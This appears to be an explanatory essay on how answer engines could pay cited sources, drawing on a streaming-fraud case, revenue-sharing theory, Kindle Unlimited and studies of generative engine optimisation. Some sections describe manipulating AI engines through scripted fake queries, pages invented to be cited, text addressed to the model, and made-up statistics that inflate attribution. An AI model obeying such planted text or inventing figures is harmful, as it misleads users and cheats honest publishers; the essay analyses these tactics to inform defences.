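Smith received several warnings. A distributor told him in March 2018 that one song showed signs of abuse, and in October it planned to withdraw all his releases. A streaming platform concluded in 2019 that he was cheating. He denied everything and carried on. In spring 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective, a non-profit body that distributes some songwriters' royalties in the United States, stopped paying him. Prosecutors charged him in September 2024.

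On 19 March 2026 Smith pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries at most five years in prison, and agreed to forfeit the proceeds, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. The indictment had put the proceeds above $10 million, but Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026) gives $8,091,843.64. Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). In 2024 a Danish court also gave 18 months to a man who had used bots to play 689 tracks, and an appeal court later raised his sentence to 24 months.

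Prosecutors had asked for closer to four years. In *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, Cooke (2026) reports that Smith's lawyers argued against prison partly by saying that the scheme barely affected any artist or songwriter. That is roughly true for each individual. Smith took about $1.2 million a year on average, and in *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms*, Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues (2025) report that the music streaming industry had revenue of $27.6 billion in 2023. On those figures, an artist who earned $50,000 a year from streaming lost about $2 a year. But the small losses add up to nearly everything Smith gained, and nobody lost enough to go looking for him. Ghosh and colleagues cite an estimate that streaming fraud costs the industry $300 million a year.

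### Why a paying account can pay for itself

Smith's accounts paid for their subscriptions, but the scheme worked because the fee was flat while the royalties grew with use. The platforms divide royalties by the pro-rata rule. CMU, a music-business news service, explains that this lets fraudsters take out more in royalties than their subscriptions cost, until someone catches them. Smith owned both the compositions and the recordings, so each fake play drew on two royalty pools, one for songwriters and one for performers.

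The thousands of artist names served only to hide the plays. They did not increase his income, because the pro-rata rule pays the same for a million plays whether they belong to one artist or a thousand.

An answer engine with a flat subscription and a pro-rata pool would have the same weakness. In Example 1, 1,000 subscribers pay $5 a month each, the operator pays out 80%, and 40,000 citations share $4,000. Suppose a producer opens one more account and uses a script to ask questions that trigger 2,000 citations of the producer's own pages. The pool grows to $4,004, the total number of citations grows to 42,000, and the producer collects

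2,000 ÷ 42,000 × $4,004 = $190.67

for a $5 fee. Almost all of that comes from other producers, who together lose $186.67. An honest site with 1,000 citations now gets $95.33 instead of $100. Ten such accounts would cost $50 and collect $1,347, and the honest site would be down to $67.

The number of fake citations needed to break even is quite small. Let *p* be the subscription price, α the share of revenue that the operator pays out, and *c̄* the average number of citations per subscriber. In a large pool each citation earns about α*p* ÷ *c̄*, so an account that triggers *x* citations of its owner's pages gets back more than its fee when

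*x* × α*p* ÷ *c̄* > *p*, or *x* > *c̄* ÷ α

The threshold is average use divided by α, the share paid out. In Example 1 it is 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 citations, a quarter more than the average subscriber triggers. Raising the subscription price doesn't change the threshold, because pay per citation rises in the same proportion. A smaller α raises the threshold but reduces what honest producers earn. If the operator paid out only 10%, the threshold would be 400 citations.

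Unlike a listener choosing a song, a user can't choose which pages the engine cites, but a producer can get around this by publishing a page about an obscure or invented plant disease and then asking about it. The engine will cite the page because nothing else on the web answers the question. At one citation per question, 2,000 citations a month take about 67 questions a day, roughly a tenth of the number of songs each of Smith's accounts played daily.

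Scoring each source's contribution makes this fraud more profitable. Suppose the operator of Example 1 pays by MaxShapley scores, averaged over all questions as Ye and Yoganarasimhan suggest for subscriptions. If an ordinary answer has three citations and a total score of 0.85, as in Example 2, the 1,000 honest subscribers generate about 13,300 answers worth a total of 11,300 points. A question written for a single page gives that page a score of 1, because it really is the only useful source. The producer's 2,000 questions then earn 15% of the pool, or $601.

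### Dividing each subscriber's fee separately

The per-user rule, which Ghosh and colleagues call UserProp, splits each subscriber's fee only among the sources that this subscriber's questions drew on:

payment to producer *j* = Σ α*p* × *w*ᵢⱼ ÷ *W*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the number of times subscriber *i*'s answers cited producer *j*, *W*ᵢ is the subscriber's total number of citations, and the sum runs over all subscribers. A producer with a fake account gets back at most 80% of that account's fee, or $4, however many questions the script asks. The producer therefore loses at least $1 a month per account, and the other producers lose nothing.

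Ghosh and colleagues study rules like these in a general model where subscribers pay a flat fee of one unit and the platform passes on a fraction α. They define several ways a rule can resist manipulation.

A rule is fraud-proof if adding any number of fake subscribers never raises the payments to any group of producers by more than those subscribers' fees. It is bribery-proof if changing the behaviour of existing subscribers never raises a group's payments by more than one fee for each subscriber who changed. Bribery includes click farms, where people with genuine accounts listen on demand. Checking one subscriber at a time is enough for either property, because if each new account adds at most one fee to a group's payments, a thousand accounts add at most a thousand fees.

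In general, neither fraud-proofness nor bribery-proofness guarantees the other. Ghosh and colleagues construct a bribery-proof rule that is not fraud-proof and, for any platform that keeps a cut, a fraud-proof rule that is not bribery-proof. Fraud-proofness implies bribery-proofness only if the platform pays out everything.

Sybil-proofness, a protection against false identities, requires that a group of producers earn the same total after splitting into more names or merging, as long as each subscriber's total use of the group stays the same. The strong version also requires this when uses of the group shift between subscribers and only the overall totals stay the same.

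| Rule | Fraud-proof | Bribery-proof | Sybil-proof | Strongly Sybil-proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-rata | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Per-user | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Equal split of each fee | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| ScaledUserProp | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The equal split divides each subscriber's fee equally among all the producers the subscriber used, regardless of how often each was used. Suppose a subscriber's $4 fee is split between two sites, which get $2 each. If one site starts publishing under two names and the subscriber's answers cite both, the fee is split into three shares of $1.33, and that site's owner collects $2.67. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, two economists who study revenue sharing at streaming platforms, showed that this rule is the Shapley value of a game played by the artists. Like other Shapley payments, it is vulnerable to false names.

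The per-user rule and the equal split are both user-additive, meaning that a producer's total payment is the sum of what each subscriber would have generated alone. This makes the proof that they are fraud-proof short. Adding a subscriber never reduces anyone's payment, and the increases total α of one fee, so no group of producers can gain more than that. The same limit applies to bribery, because changing a subscriber's habits has the same effect on payments as removing the subscriber and adding them back with new habits. No producer gains from the removal, and no group gains more than α of one fee from the return.

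Giving every subscriber equal weight is not enough to prevent fraud. Ghosh and colleagues scaled each user's activity to the same total, then tested eight methods from research on how groups divide a budget. One was the same as the per-user rule, and the other seven failed all three tests. One of the seven pays each producer according to its median share across subscribers. If 500 subscribers use only site A and 501 use only site B, A's median share is zero. Adding one fake subscriber who uses only A creates a tie, and A collects half the pool, about $2,000 in Example 1.

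Even the per-user rule doesn't stop copying. Sybil-proofness assumes that a producer who splits into two names gets the same total use as before. That is reasonable in music, where each play counts for only one song, but in an answer engine a copied page can win a second citation in the same answer.

Bribery-proofness also assumes that a briber pays the whole fee. But a producer might pay an existing subscriber a dollar to run a script overnight. If the subscriber's own questions generate 40 citations and the script generates 1,960, the producer gets 98% of the $4, or $3.92, for a profit of $2.92. A malicious browser extension that ran the script in 100 subscribers' accounts would collect $392 a month without paying any bribes. Under the pro-rata rule, the same extension would collect about $3,300.

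### Searching the records for cheats

An operator might prefer to keep the pro-rata rule and look for fraud in its records. Ghosh and colleagues prove that one natural version of this search is computationally intractable. Heavy use by itself proves little, since some people play music all day, so their search looks for groups of artists that profit from suspicious users. For a group *U*, they define the potentially suspicious profit as

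PSP(*U*) = max over *V* of [ payment to *U* with everyone − payment to *U* without the users in *V* − fees paid by *V* ]

The platform has to find a group of at most *k* artists for which this profit is large. With *k* = 1, a cheat could avoid detection by spreading the plays over several artist names. Without a limit on *k*, the search would pick out honest artists with devoted fans.

Deciding whether such a group exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method can handle every case unless P = NP. Ghosh and colleagues prove this by starting from a problem already known to be hard. Given a list of people and the clubs they belong to, the task is to find at least ℓ people who together belong to no more than δ clubs. The proof turns each person into a user and each club into an artist, and has every user play the artist for each of their clubs once. Plays of one extra artist bring each of these users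 up to *d* + 1 plays, where *d* is the largest number of clubs that anyone belongs to. Many dummy users, who each play only an artist of their own, keep the pay per play just under 1 ÷ *d* of a fee.

If all *d* + 1 of a user's plays go to the suspected group, the group earns slightly more than one fee from that user, for a profit of about 1 ÷ *d*. If even one play goes elsewhere, the group earns at most one fee and makes no profit. A group of δ + 1 artists therefore has a large suspicious profit only if ℓ users played nobody else, and finding that group would also solve the problem about the clubs.

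The theorem describes the worst case, and real platforms know more than who played what. The Mechanical Licensing Collective questioned Smith partly because he seemed to write songs impossibly fast, and the model leaves out this kind of evidence. But the theorem helps explain why Smith's method of spreading plays over thousands of names would work well against anyone who has only the play counts.

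### What fraud-proof rules give up

Ghosh and colleagues prove that the pro-rata rule is the only neutral rule that is strongly Sybil-proof. A rule is neutral if two producers who swapped all their uses would also swap payments. Under a strongly Sybil-proof rule, a producer's payment can depend only on its own total uses, everyone's total uses and the number of subscribers. If a producer splits in two, the parts must together earn what the whole did, so payment must be proportional to use. A producer with all the uses would receive the whole pool, so each producer's share of the pool must equal its share of uses, which is the pro-rata rule.

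An operator that wants to stop fake accounts therefore has to let payments depend on who asked the questions. Under the per-user rule, a citation is worth 40 cents if the subscriber triggered only ten that month, and 1 cent if they triggered 400. A producer therefore gains by attracting people who rarely use the engine, which is legal but has little to do with how useful the producer's pages are.

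The other limit concerns pay per use, a producer's payment divided by its number of uses. Under the pro-rata rule, every producer gets the same pay per use. Ghosh and colleagues call the ratio between the highest and lowest pay per use the maximum envy, and prove that any rule that always keeps this ratio below a fixed number is neither fraud-proof nor bribery-proof.

Example 1 shows why. Suppose the operator promises that no citation will ever earn more than ten times as much as another. A producer's fake account triggers 1.2 million citations. Even if each is worth a tenth of an honest one, together they outweigh the 40,000 honest citations by three to one, and the producer collects $3,003 for a $5 fee. If the promise were 100 to 1, the producer could collect the same amount by asking ten times as many questions. An operator can prevent this by limiting use, since 1.2 million citations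 a month is about 28 a minute. But to make the pro-rata rule safe in Example 1, it would have to limit every subscriber to 50 citations a month, including honest people who ask only a little more than average.

### Paying per use, up to the fee

Ghosh and colleagues' own rule, ScaledUserProp, limits what each subscriber's use can pay out and leaves the use itself alone. Every use earns the same rate γ until the subscriber's total payout reaches the whole fee. Beyond that point, further use only divides the same fee more finely. The operator sets γ so that the payouts add up to its promised share of revenue:

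Σ min(γ × *W*ᵢ, *p*) = α × *p* × *n*

where *n* is the number of subscribers. In Example 1 with the fake account, the 2,000 citations hit the limit and pay out exactly $5. The 1,000 honest subscribers' citations share the remaining $3,999 of the $4,004 pool, at just under 10 cents each. The fraudster breaks even and the honest producers lose $1 between them.

The limit takes effect above *c̄* ÷ α uses, the break-even point for a fake account under the pro-rata rule. If no subscriber uses the service more than that, the two rules pay identical amounts. The smaller the share paid out, the more ScaledUserProp resembles pro-rata. At 80%, it treats all subscribers' citations alike up to 1.25 times average use, and at the 50% that ProRata shares, up to twice the average. At 100%, it is the same as the per-user rule.

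The operator pays for this by keeping a larger cut from light users. **Example 4** keeps the 1,000 subscribers and the $4,000 pool, but half of the subscribers trigger 10 citations a month and half trigger 70. All the light users' citations go to site L, and all the heavy users' citations go to site H.

| | Pro-rata | Per-user | ScaledUserProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per citation, light users | 10.0¢ | 40.0¢ | 30.0¢ |
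| Pay per citation, heavy users | 10.0¢ | 5.7¢ | 7.1¢ |
| Site L, 5,000 citations | $500 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| Site H, 35,000 citations | $3,500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| An extra $5 account with 2,000 citations of its owner's pages | $191 | $4 | $5 |

Here the gap in pay per citation is 7 to 1 under the per-user rule. ScaledUserProp cuts it to about 4 to 1 by giving the operator $2 of each light user's $5 and nothing from the heavy users.

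Breaking even is a weak deterrent, and it depends on the operator using the right fee. Ghosh and colleagues' model has a single price, but Smith bought discounted family plans. If an operator sells six accounts for $12 but its payment formula treats each as a $5 subscriber, each account costs the fraudster $2 and returns $5 under ScaledUserProp or $4 under the per-user rule, so fraud is profitable under both rules. Free trials have the same effect. The operator has to limit the payout from each account to the money it actually received for that account.

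Ghosh and colleagues tested the rules on records of 27 billion plays of 439,000 artists by about 583,000 listeners. For each rule, they compared the pay per play of the 100 best-paid and 100 worst-paid artists with the uniform pro-rata rate, at different values of α. ScaledUserProp came closest to the pro-rata rate, especially when the platform kept a substantial cut, and the equal split was furthest. Most of the improvement came from lowering the highest rates, which ScaledUserProp did noticeably even when the platform paid out more than 90%. The lowest rates rose only gradually as the share paid out fell. The artists with the highest pay per play had mostly occasional listeners, like site L.

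Ghosh and colleagues also simulated 10,000 users and 1,000 artists, with each user playing a random selection. The gaps between rules were much smaller there, and the per-user rule and the equal split were almost indistinguishable. They note that their simulation did not let some artists attract mainly avid or mainly casual listeners. The gaps therefore depend on how users are distributed among producers, and answer engines may not resemble music in this respect.

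### The dispute over whose money it is

In those tests, a rule is fair if it pays about the same for every play. Many supporters of the per-user rule reject that standard because they think it unfair that heavy listeners decide where light listeners' money goes. In Example 4, the light users pay half of the fees, but under the pro-rata rule only an eighth of the pool reaches the site they use.

Ghosh and colleagues list economic, legal and empirical work in favour of the per-user rule, including a 2018 law article by Dimont that calls for per-subscriber royalties. For the theoretical case, they cite Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, who studied which basic principles lead to each rule and analysed a family of rules between pro-rata and per-user payment. Lei (2023), however, pointed out shortcomings of the per-user rule, judging the rules by the lowest payment any artist receives and by how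 the rules perform when artists can vary the quality of their music.

Combining the two rules makes the fraud profitable again, though the compromise is attractive for its fairness. If the operator in Example 1 divides 90% of the pool per user and 10% pro-rata, the fake account with 2,000 citations earns $22.67, and it becomes profitable at about 140 citations instead of 50. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero proposed a test for manipulation called click-fraud-proofness, under which one user's change of behaviour can't alter any single artist's payment by more than the fee. Ghosh and colleagues' bribery-proofness is stricter because it limits the gain of a whole group. Under the weaker test, one busy account could add $4 to the payment of each of 100 sites that secretly share an owner.

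The per-user rule can also penalise a producer for reaching more people. Ghosh and colleagues test for this with the Pigou-Dalton principle from welfare economics: if total use is unchanged, a source used evenly by more people should not earn less than one that depends on a few. Suppose one subscriber's answers cite site X once and site Y twice, and another's cite X nine times. With $4 from each subscriber, Y earns $2.67. If one of Y's two citations comes from the second subscriber instead, Y reaches twice as many people but earns only $2.40. Spreading the same use over more people never lowers a producer's earnings under the pro-rata rule or the equal split, but it can under ScaledUserProp.

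The strongest argument for per-user payment in music is weaker for answer engines. A fan chooses an artist and can reasonably want the fee to go to that artist, whereas someone who asks about weeds usually has no idea which sites the engine will use. Per-user payment would also make small producers' incomes depend heavily on whether the engine happened to cite them for a few people who hardly use the service. If a subscriber asks only one question in a month and the answer cites three pages, each page gets $1.33, more than 13 times the pro-rata rate.

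Fraud is a better reason to prefer the per-user rule for AI answers than for music streaming. Smith needed hundreds of thousands of songs, while a language model can write a page about an invented disease in a minute. ScaledUserProp is a reasonable compromise for an operator that wants nearly equal pay per citation, provided that the operator uses the fee actually paid and can absorb the smaller margin on its heavy users.

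### Free users and advertising

All of these guarantees rely on the fraudster paying a fee. Many people use answer engines without paying, and Ghosh and colleagues leave services with both subscriptions and a free, ad-funded tier for future work.

If free users' questions count towards the subscribers' pool, fraud costs almost nothing. In Example 1, a free account that triggers 2,000 citations earns its owner $190, and the break-even point falls from 50 citations to one. The owner's only expenses are opening the account and running a script.

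An operator could instead pay for free questions only out of the advertising money they bring in, which is the per-user rule applied to advertisements. The payout would then never exceed what the account generated, but the money would come from advertisers rather than the fraudster. Suppose an advertiser pays 1 cent each time an advertisement appears beside an answer, and sources get 80% of it. A script that asks 2,000 questions a month from a free account earns $16, and the advertiser pays for 2,000 showings that no person saw. If the advertiser pays only for clicks, the script has to click as well. Other producers are safe under this arrangement, but the operator has to protect its advertisers from fake users.

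Leaving free use out of the count would remove the problem for producers' pay, but honest sites would lose income. A site that explains welfare benefits, for example, probably has more readers who don't subscribe, and it could help thousands of them without earning anything.

### Software agents

Software agents cause problems even when nobody is cheating. An agent that runs continuously on a cloud computer, as Smith's accounts did, can trigger thousands of citations a month because it searches so often. Suppose 100 of the subscribers in Example 1 use such agents, each triggering 2,000 citations, and the other 900 carry on as before. The total rises to 236,000 citations, worth 1.7 cents each under the pro-rata rule. The 900 ordinary subscribers supply $3,600 of the pool, but the sources they use receive only $610. Those sources would receive $3,600 under the per-user rule and $3,500 under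 ScaledUserProp.

Legitimate agents also make fakes harder to recognise, because heavy automated use is no longer unusual. They increase average use, which raises the pro-rata break-even point to 295 citations, but a script can reach that in a day.

Many developers pay for AI services according to use, but charging for each question makes fake queries unprofitable only if the operator divides each question's fee among that question's own sources. Suppose an operator charges 10 cents a question, shares 80% of it, and cites three pages in an average answer. If the money goes into a common pool that pays per citation, each citation earns 2.7 cents. A producer whose question brings up four of their own pages gets back 10.7 cents for the 10 cents spent. Fake queries are profitable above 3.75 citations per question, which is again average use divided by the share paid out (3 ÷ 0.8). If the sources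 of each answer instead share only the 8 cents from that question, the producer loses at least 2 cents each time.

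## Content written to be retrieved and cited

A producer who can no longer profit from fake questions can still edit pages so that answer engines retrieve and cite them more often when answering other people's real questions. This is called generative engine optimisation (GEO), and it requires no false accounts. At present it mostly wins attention, but under a payment scheme it would also bring in money.

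Search companies have dealt with the same behaviour for decades. Google's early ranking counted a link to a page as a vote for it, so site owners built link farms, groups of sites that existed to link to one another. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) cites research on link spam from as early as 2005. Content farms hired writers to produce cheap articles matched to popular searches. Google's Panda update of February 2011 demoted sites with thin or copied text and, by Google's count, noticeably changed the results of about 12% of US searches. Its Penguin update of April 2012 targeted artificial links. In March 2024 Google banned "scaled content abuse", the mass production of pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or software write them.

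A page that Google has removed from search can't appear in an AI Overview or earn anything from one. But most generative engine optimization (GEO) is too mild to break a spam policy. It resembles what authors did when Amazon started paying them from a shared pool.

### Kindle Unlimited's two rules

Subscribers to Amazon's Kindle Unlimited pay a flat monthly fee to borrow ebooks. Self-published authors who enrol their books share a fund whose size Amazon sets each month. Until July 2015, an author earned one share of the fund each time a borrower read 10% of a book. *228 KENPs is average read per borrow on Kindle Unlimited* (2015) puts the payment in June 2015 at $1.35 a borrow and the total for the year to that month at $89.5 million.

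A borrower passed 10% of a 20-page story on page 2 and of a 400-page novel on page 40. Both earned $1.35, so the story paid twenty times as much per page written. Overland's *Welcome to the jungle* (2015) describes writers gaming the system with short works, and *228 KENPs* mentions a "mini industry" of very short books. Writers of longer books complained, and Publishers Weekly reported that many said their earnings had dropped.

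From 1 July 2015 Amazon divided the fund by pages read instead. BroadwayWorld's *Amazon Kindle announces the new policy* reproduces the notice, which promised payment for each page a customer read for the first time. The rate for July was 0.578 cents a page. A 20-page story that had earned $1.35 now earned 12 cents, and a customer had to read about 234 pages of a book for it to earn the old payment. Dodecahedron Books' *Thoughts on Kindle Unlimited, V2* (2015) calculated that its author's novels, which ran to 1,000 standardised pages or more, would earn about $6 a borrow, and called this "a very nice rate indeed".

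Advice to authors changed within days. The Write Life's *Into Kindle Publishing?*, dated 9 July 2015, recommended writing longer books, because a 200-page book would earn twice as much as a 100-page one read in full the same number of times. The advice is sound for a good long novel, but it also works for padding, because a page of repetition earns as much as a page of story if the reader turns it.

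Pages read soon grew faster than the fund. Cader (2015), in *Amazon KU Payment Drops 11 Percent For August*, reports that Amazon raised the fund from $11.3 million to $11.8 million between July and August, but the rate fell to 0.514 cents a page because readers read 2.3 billion pages. July's figures imply a little under 2 billion pages. An author whose readership held steady therefore lost 11% in a month, the usual risk of a pro-rata pool. For a 100,000-word book read to the end, *Kindle Unlimited KENP payout for August falls 10% to $0.0051 per page* (2015) puts the payout at $3.04 in July and $2.72 in August.

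Amazon has since capped payment at 3,000 pages per title per customer, according to a rule reproduced in Pharmaceutical Intelligence's *Royalties in Kindle Unlimited and Kindle Owners’ Lending Library* (2019). At the August 2015 rate, 3,000 pages come to $15.42, more than the service's current monthly fee of $11.99, so one very long book could cover a fake reader's subscription.

The service still divides its fund by pages. McNeal (2026), in *Kindle Unlimited is dropping the Unlimited to go Plus*, reports that Amazon renamed it Kindle Plus in October without changing the rules or the price. Amazon's *Royalties in Kindle+* says that an author earns nothing more when a customer listens to pages they have already read. It also forbids authors to reward customers for reading, even with a discount or a prize draw, and mentions systems that monitor for manipulation. The scheme has survived despite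 its distortions, as Amazon reports that authors in the programme earned a total of $67.0 million in June 2026.

People choose Kindle books and stop reading when they get bored, which limits how much an author can pad them. Answer engines lack this protection because a language model reads whatever the engine retrieves. If an operator pays per citation, producers have a reason to write many short pages. If it pays by the amount of text an answer draws from a page, they have a reason to give the model more text to draw on.

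### Edits that win a larger share of the answer

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named generative engine optimization (GEO) in their paper *GEO*. They collected 10,000 questions and the top five Google results for each, then had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, write a cited answer from the five pages. Next they picked one page at random, had a language model edit it in one of nine ways, and generated the answer again.

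*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) surveys the results of 45 studies. The main measure is the number of words in the sentences that cite a page, divided by the number of words in the answer, with later sentences counting for less. The shares of the five pages add up to 100%.

| Edit to the page | Average share of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Add keywords from the question | 17.7% |
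| Cite sources | 24.6% |
| Improve the fluency | 24.7% |
| Add statistics | 25.2% |
| Add quotations | 27.2% |

Adding quotations raised a page's share of visibility from 19.3% to 27.2%, which is the source of the common marketing claim that generative engine optimization (GEO) raises visibility by 40%. If an operator divided 30 cents per answer by these shares, adding quotations would raise the page's payment from 5.8 to 8.2 cents, and the other four pages would lose the difference. The lowest-ranked pages gained most. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations, the page ranked fifth more than doubled its share, while the page ranked first lost 30% of its share.

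Martinez points out that the edited page was always one of the five that the model received. The experiment therefore measures how much of an answer a page wins after retrieval, but not whether the edit helps or hurts its chance of being retrieved. SAGEO Arena, a later test that Martinez reviews, covered both stages with 171,003 documents and 2,700 queries. Edits to the body text reduced a page's presence among the top 20 retrieved documents by about 9% and its final citations by 6%, so prose that does well with a language model may not rank well in search.

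Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, tested similar edits on about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents and found much smaller gains. They measured how far an edit moved a page up the order of citations in the answer. The edits produced a statistically significant gain in three of 54 combinations of method and subject area, all in product recommendation and none in question answering. Adding statistics usually moved a page down. The largest average gain was 0.36 places, from putting a summary for the model at the top of a retail page. Placing the unedited page first in the model's context moved it up 2.77 places.

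These results don't contradict the first study, because an engine can use more words from a page without citing it earlier. The choice of measure matters more for payment than how a page is edited. Paying by attributed words would reward pages for including quotations and statistics, while paying by citation order would mostly reward pages that rank well in traditional search.

### When everyone edits

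Puerto and colleagues also varied how many of the competing pages used the same edit, from one in ten to all ten. The average gain per page shrank steadily as more pages adopted the edit and approached zero when all of them did. This was almost unavoidable, because a page can move up a list only if another moves down.

*Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) repeated the exercise on the first study's questions with two newer open models, raising the proportion of optimised competitors from 0 to 80%. Every existing method lost visibility as that proportion rose, and pages that used a single kind of edit ended up less visible than an unedited page among unedited competitors. The paper's own method, which chooses edits based on what rivals have done, held up best but still lost 11.4%.

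A producer still has good reason to edit, because editing early increases its share and failing to edit while others do reduces it. If the pool is fixed, the total stays the same while everyone spends resources on rewriting, much as rival sites can spend half of their shared credit on duplicate pages.

### Tests on public answer engines

The strongest recent evidence comes from *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested pages on the open web. The researchers invented 80 brands in unusual product categories and built a public shopping site for them. Each brand had six products with identical specifications and nearly identical prices. One product had a plain description and plain reviews, and the researchers rewrote the text of each of the other five with a different GEO method. They then gave an engine the six addresses, asked it for the best product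 in the category, and told it to open every page before ranking the products.

If wording made no difference, each version would win about 17% of the time. The table shows how often each actually came first.

| Version of the page | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok | Claude, given the text directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 44.9% |
| CORE | 76.3% | 66.3% | 67.5% | 2.6% |
| E-GEO | 5.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 41.0% |
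| Added statistics | 10.0% | 5.0% | 11.3% | 1.3% |
| Two other methods | 6.3% | 11.3% | 13.8% | 10.3% |

CORE repeatedly rewrites a page based on how a model ranks it. Kong and colleagues used ChatGPT's rankings in the last round of rewriting, which probably helped CORE on ChatGPT, but it won by nearly as much on Gemini and Grok. Claude Sonnet 5.5 strongly preferred the plain page. Its lack of web access can't fully explain this, because other models tested the same way mostly preferred CORE's version.

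The order of the addresses also affected the results. With equal prices, CORE won 73.8% of the time on ChatGPT in one fixed order and 93.8% in the reverse order. On Gemini it won 82.5% of the time when the researchers shuffled the addresses for each brand, and under 30% in either fixed order. A publisher whose income depended on such rankings could lose most of it because of a change unrelated to its pages.

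These are recent systems, so better models haven't made the problem go away. But the engines received the addresses, so the test didn't involve searching. The products also had no rivals with a reputation, whereas a page about a real lawnmower has to compete with reviews, forum threads and the manufacturer.

Text that addresses the model instead of the reader can also win recommendations. Martinez considers a 2025 study by Nestaas and colleagues the best demonstration on commercial systems. Their manipulated pages raised an engine's recommendation rate for a made-up camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. In an earlier experiment by Pfrommer and colleagues, inserted text moved a product up about three places on one of Perplexity's commercial models. Both teams controlled the pages they tested, and the companies have changed their products since.

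Operators have disclosed little about how they counter such pages. Martinez recommends that they keep instructions separate from retrieved text, limit the authority they give any single document, and compare independent sources. A strict filter against promotional language would also hurt small firms that are simply describing what they sell.

GEO's effect on readership is much less certain. Martinez reviews a study by Watanabe and Nakayashiki of a website that adapted some of its pages for answer engines. Visits from ChatGPT to those pages rose 5.7-fold, but visits to the unchanged pages also rose 3.5-fold because ChatGPT was growing. Using a model that allowed for this growth, the researchers estimated that the changes increased visits by a further 82%, though a stricter check couldn't rule out chance. Producers may be paying for edits that do little for them. With regular payments, they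 would see which edits worked.

### Inflating a training-data score

People who supply training data can learn from their payments in the same way. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) describes a market in which providers periodically supply data to an AI developer and are paid by attribution score. A dishonest provider uses what it learned in earlier rounds to design new data whose score overstates the data's value.

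For each test output, the developer in that market pays a fixed amount for each of the *k* training items with the highest scores and nothing for the rest, because scores for minor contributions are unreliable. If *k* is 10, the tenth item earns as much as the first and the eleventh earns nothing, so a small, well-aimed change to the eleventh can earn a full payment. Google's pilot has the same kind of cutoff, since it pays only for "significant" contributions to an answer. Producers also get faster feedback from answer engines. They can edit a page and question the engine the same day, while a data provider may have to wait for the developer to train another model.

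### Better pages and higher scores

Some of these edits help readers. A gardening site improves its page when it replaces "apply in spring" with the soil temperature from the product label, and an engine that then cites the page more often is working properly. Martinez proposes four tests for telling such edits from manipulation. The facts and qualifications must remain true. Any statistics, reviews and references must be genuine. The page must inform its reader and contain no hidden commands to a model. The publisher must disclose its commercial interest and treat competitors fairly.

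All four depend on information that a citation count leaves out. An attribution score leaves most of it out too. Suppose the operator pays for the lawn answer in Example 2 by MaxShapley scores, and B's publisher adds a sentence claiming that spraying before nine in the morning kills 40% more weeds. The engine finds this useful and makes it a third point in the answer, and B is the only source that supports it. With the three points weighted equally, the payments become:

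| | Before | After B adds the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.6¢ | 6.7¢ |
| B | 5.3¢ | 14.4¢ |
| C | 14.1¢ | 8.9¢ |

B's payment nearly triples whether the publisher ran a careful trial or made the number up. The method checks whether a source supports the answer, and B supports it perfectly because the answer came from B. A made-up fact has an advantage over a real one, since honest sites won't publish it and B never has to share the credit. Shapley payment is supposed to reward producers for finding something new, but it also rewards making something up, which takes less work.

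Made-up numbers are a realistic worry. Kong and colleagues used software to compare each rewritten description with the product's specifications, and it flagged all 80 descriptions from the method that adds statistics. One included an "18% improvement in heat retention" that was not in the specifications. The method's prompt allows hypothetical data. Three people checked a sample of 50 descriptions from all five methods, and the majority agreed with the software on every one.

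Moving the flagged products to the bottom of the rankings removed any gains from invented statistics. It also helped CORE, whose winning rate on ChatGPT rose from 82.5% to 86.3% in the test with equal prices. The software had flagged only one of CORE's 80 descriptions for false figures, because CORE mostly won without making up numbers. Each brand's six products were the same, so CORE's wins did not benefit shoppers.

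### Publishers who keep adjusting

Two papers from 2026 use game theory to ask where this competition leads. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, model each page as a point in space, where nearby points have similar content. Each publisher starts with the page it would naturally write. The engine's answer is a blend of the *k* pages closest to the question and the model's own knowledge. A rule then divides credit for the answer according to how close each page is to it, and publisher *i* receives

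payoff = share of the credit − λ × distance from its original page

Here λ is the cost of drifting away from what the publisher wanted to say. Publishers take turns, and each moves its page if doing so raises its payoff. The ecosystem is stable if they reach a point where no publisher can gain by moving.

Dekel and colleagues compare three rules for dividing credit among pages. Winner-takes-all gives the page closest to the answer all the credit. The softmax rule gives each page a share proportional to e^(−β × distance), so a larger β gives the closest pages a larger share. The linear rule starts from equal shares and adjusts them by how much closer a page is than its rivals are on average. Suppose three pages are at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 from an answer, and the third page's publisher considers an edit that would reduce its distance to 0.05. For simplicity, assume the edit doesn't change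 the answer.

| Rule | Shares before the edit | Third page's share after it |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100% |
| Softmax (β = 1) | 38%, 34%, 28% | 36% |
| Linear (steepest version) | 40%, 35%, 25% | 37% |

If the edit costs the publisher as much as 20% of the credit's value, it is worth making only under winner-takes-all. Under that rule, however, publishers may never stop rewriting their pages. Dekel and colleagues prove that some games under it have no stable point, and in their simulations with five publishers, the vast majority did not settle within 1,000 moves. The softmax rule usually settled but can cycle forever when β is large. The linear rule is guaranteed to settle only if the engine uses every publisher's page to write the answer, which an engine that searches the web cannot do.

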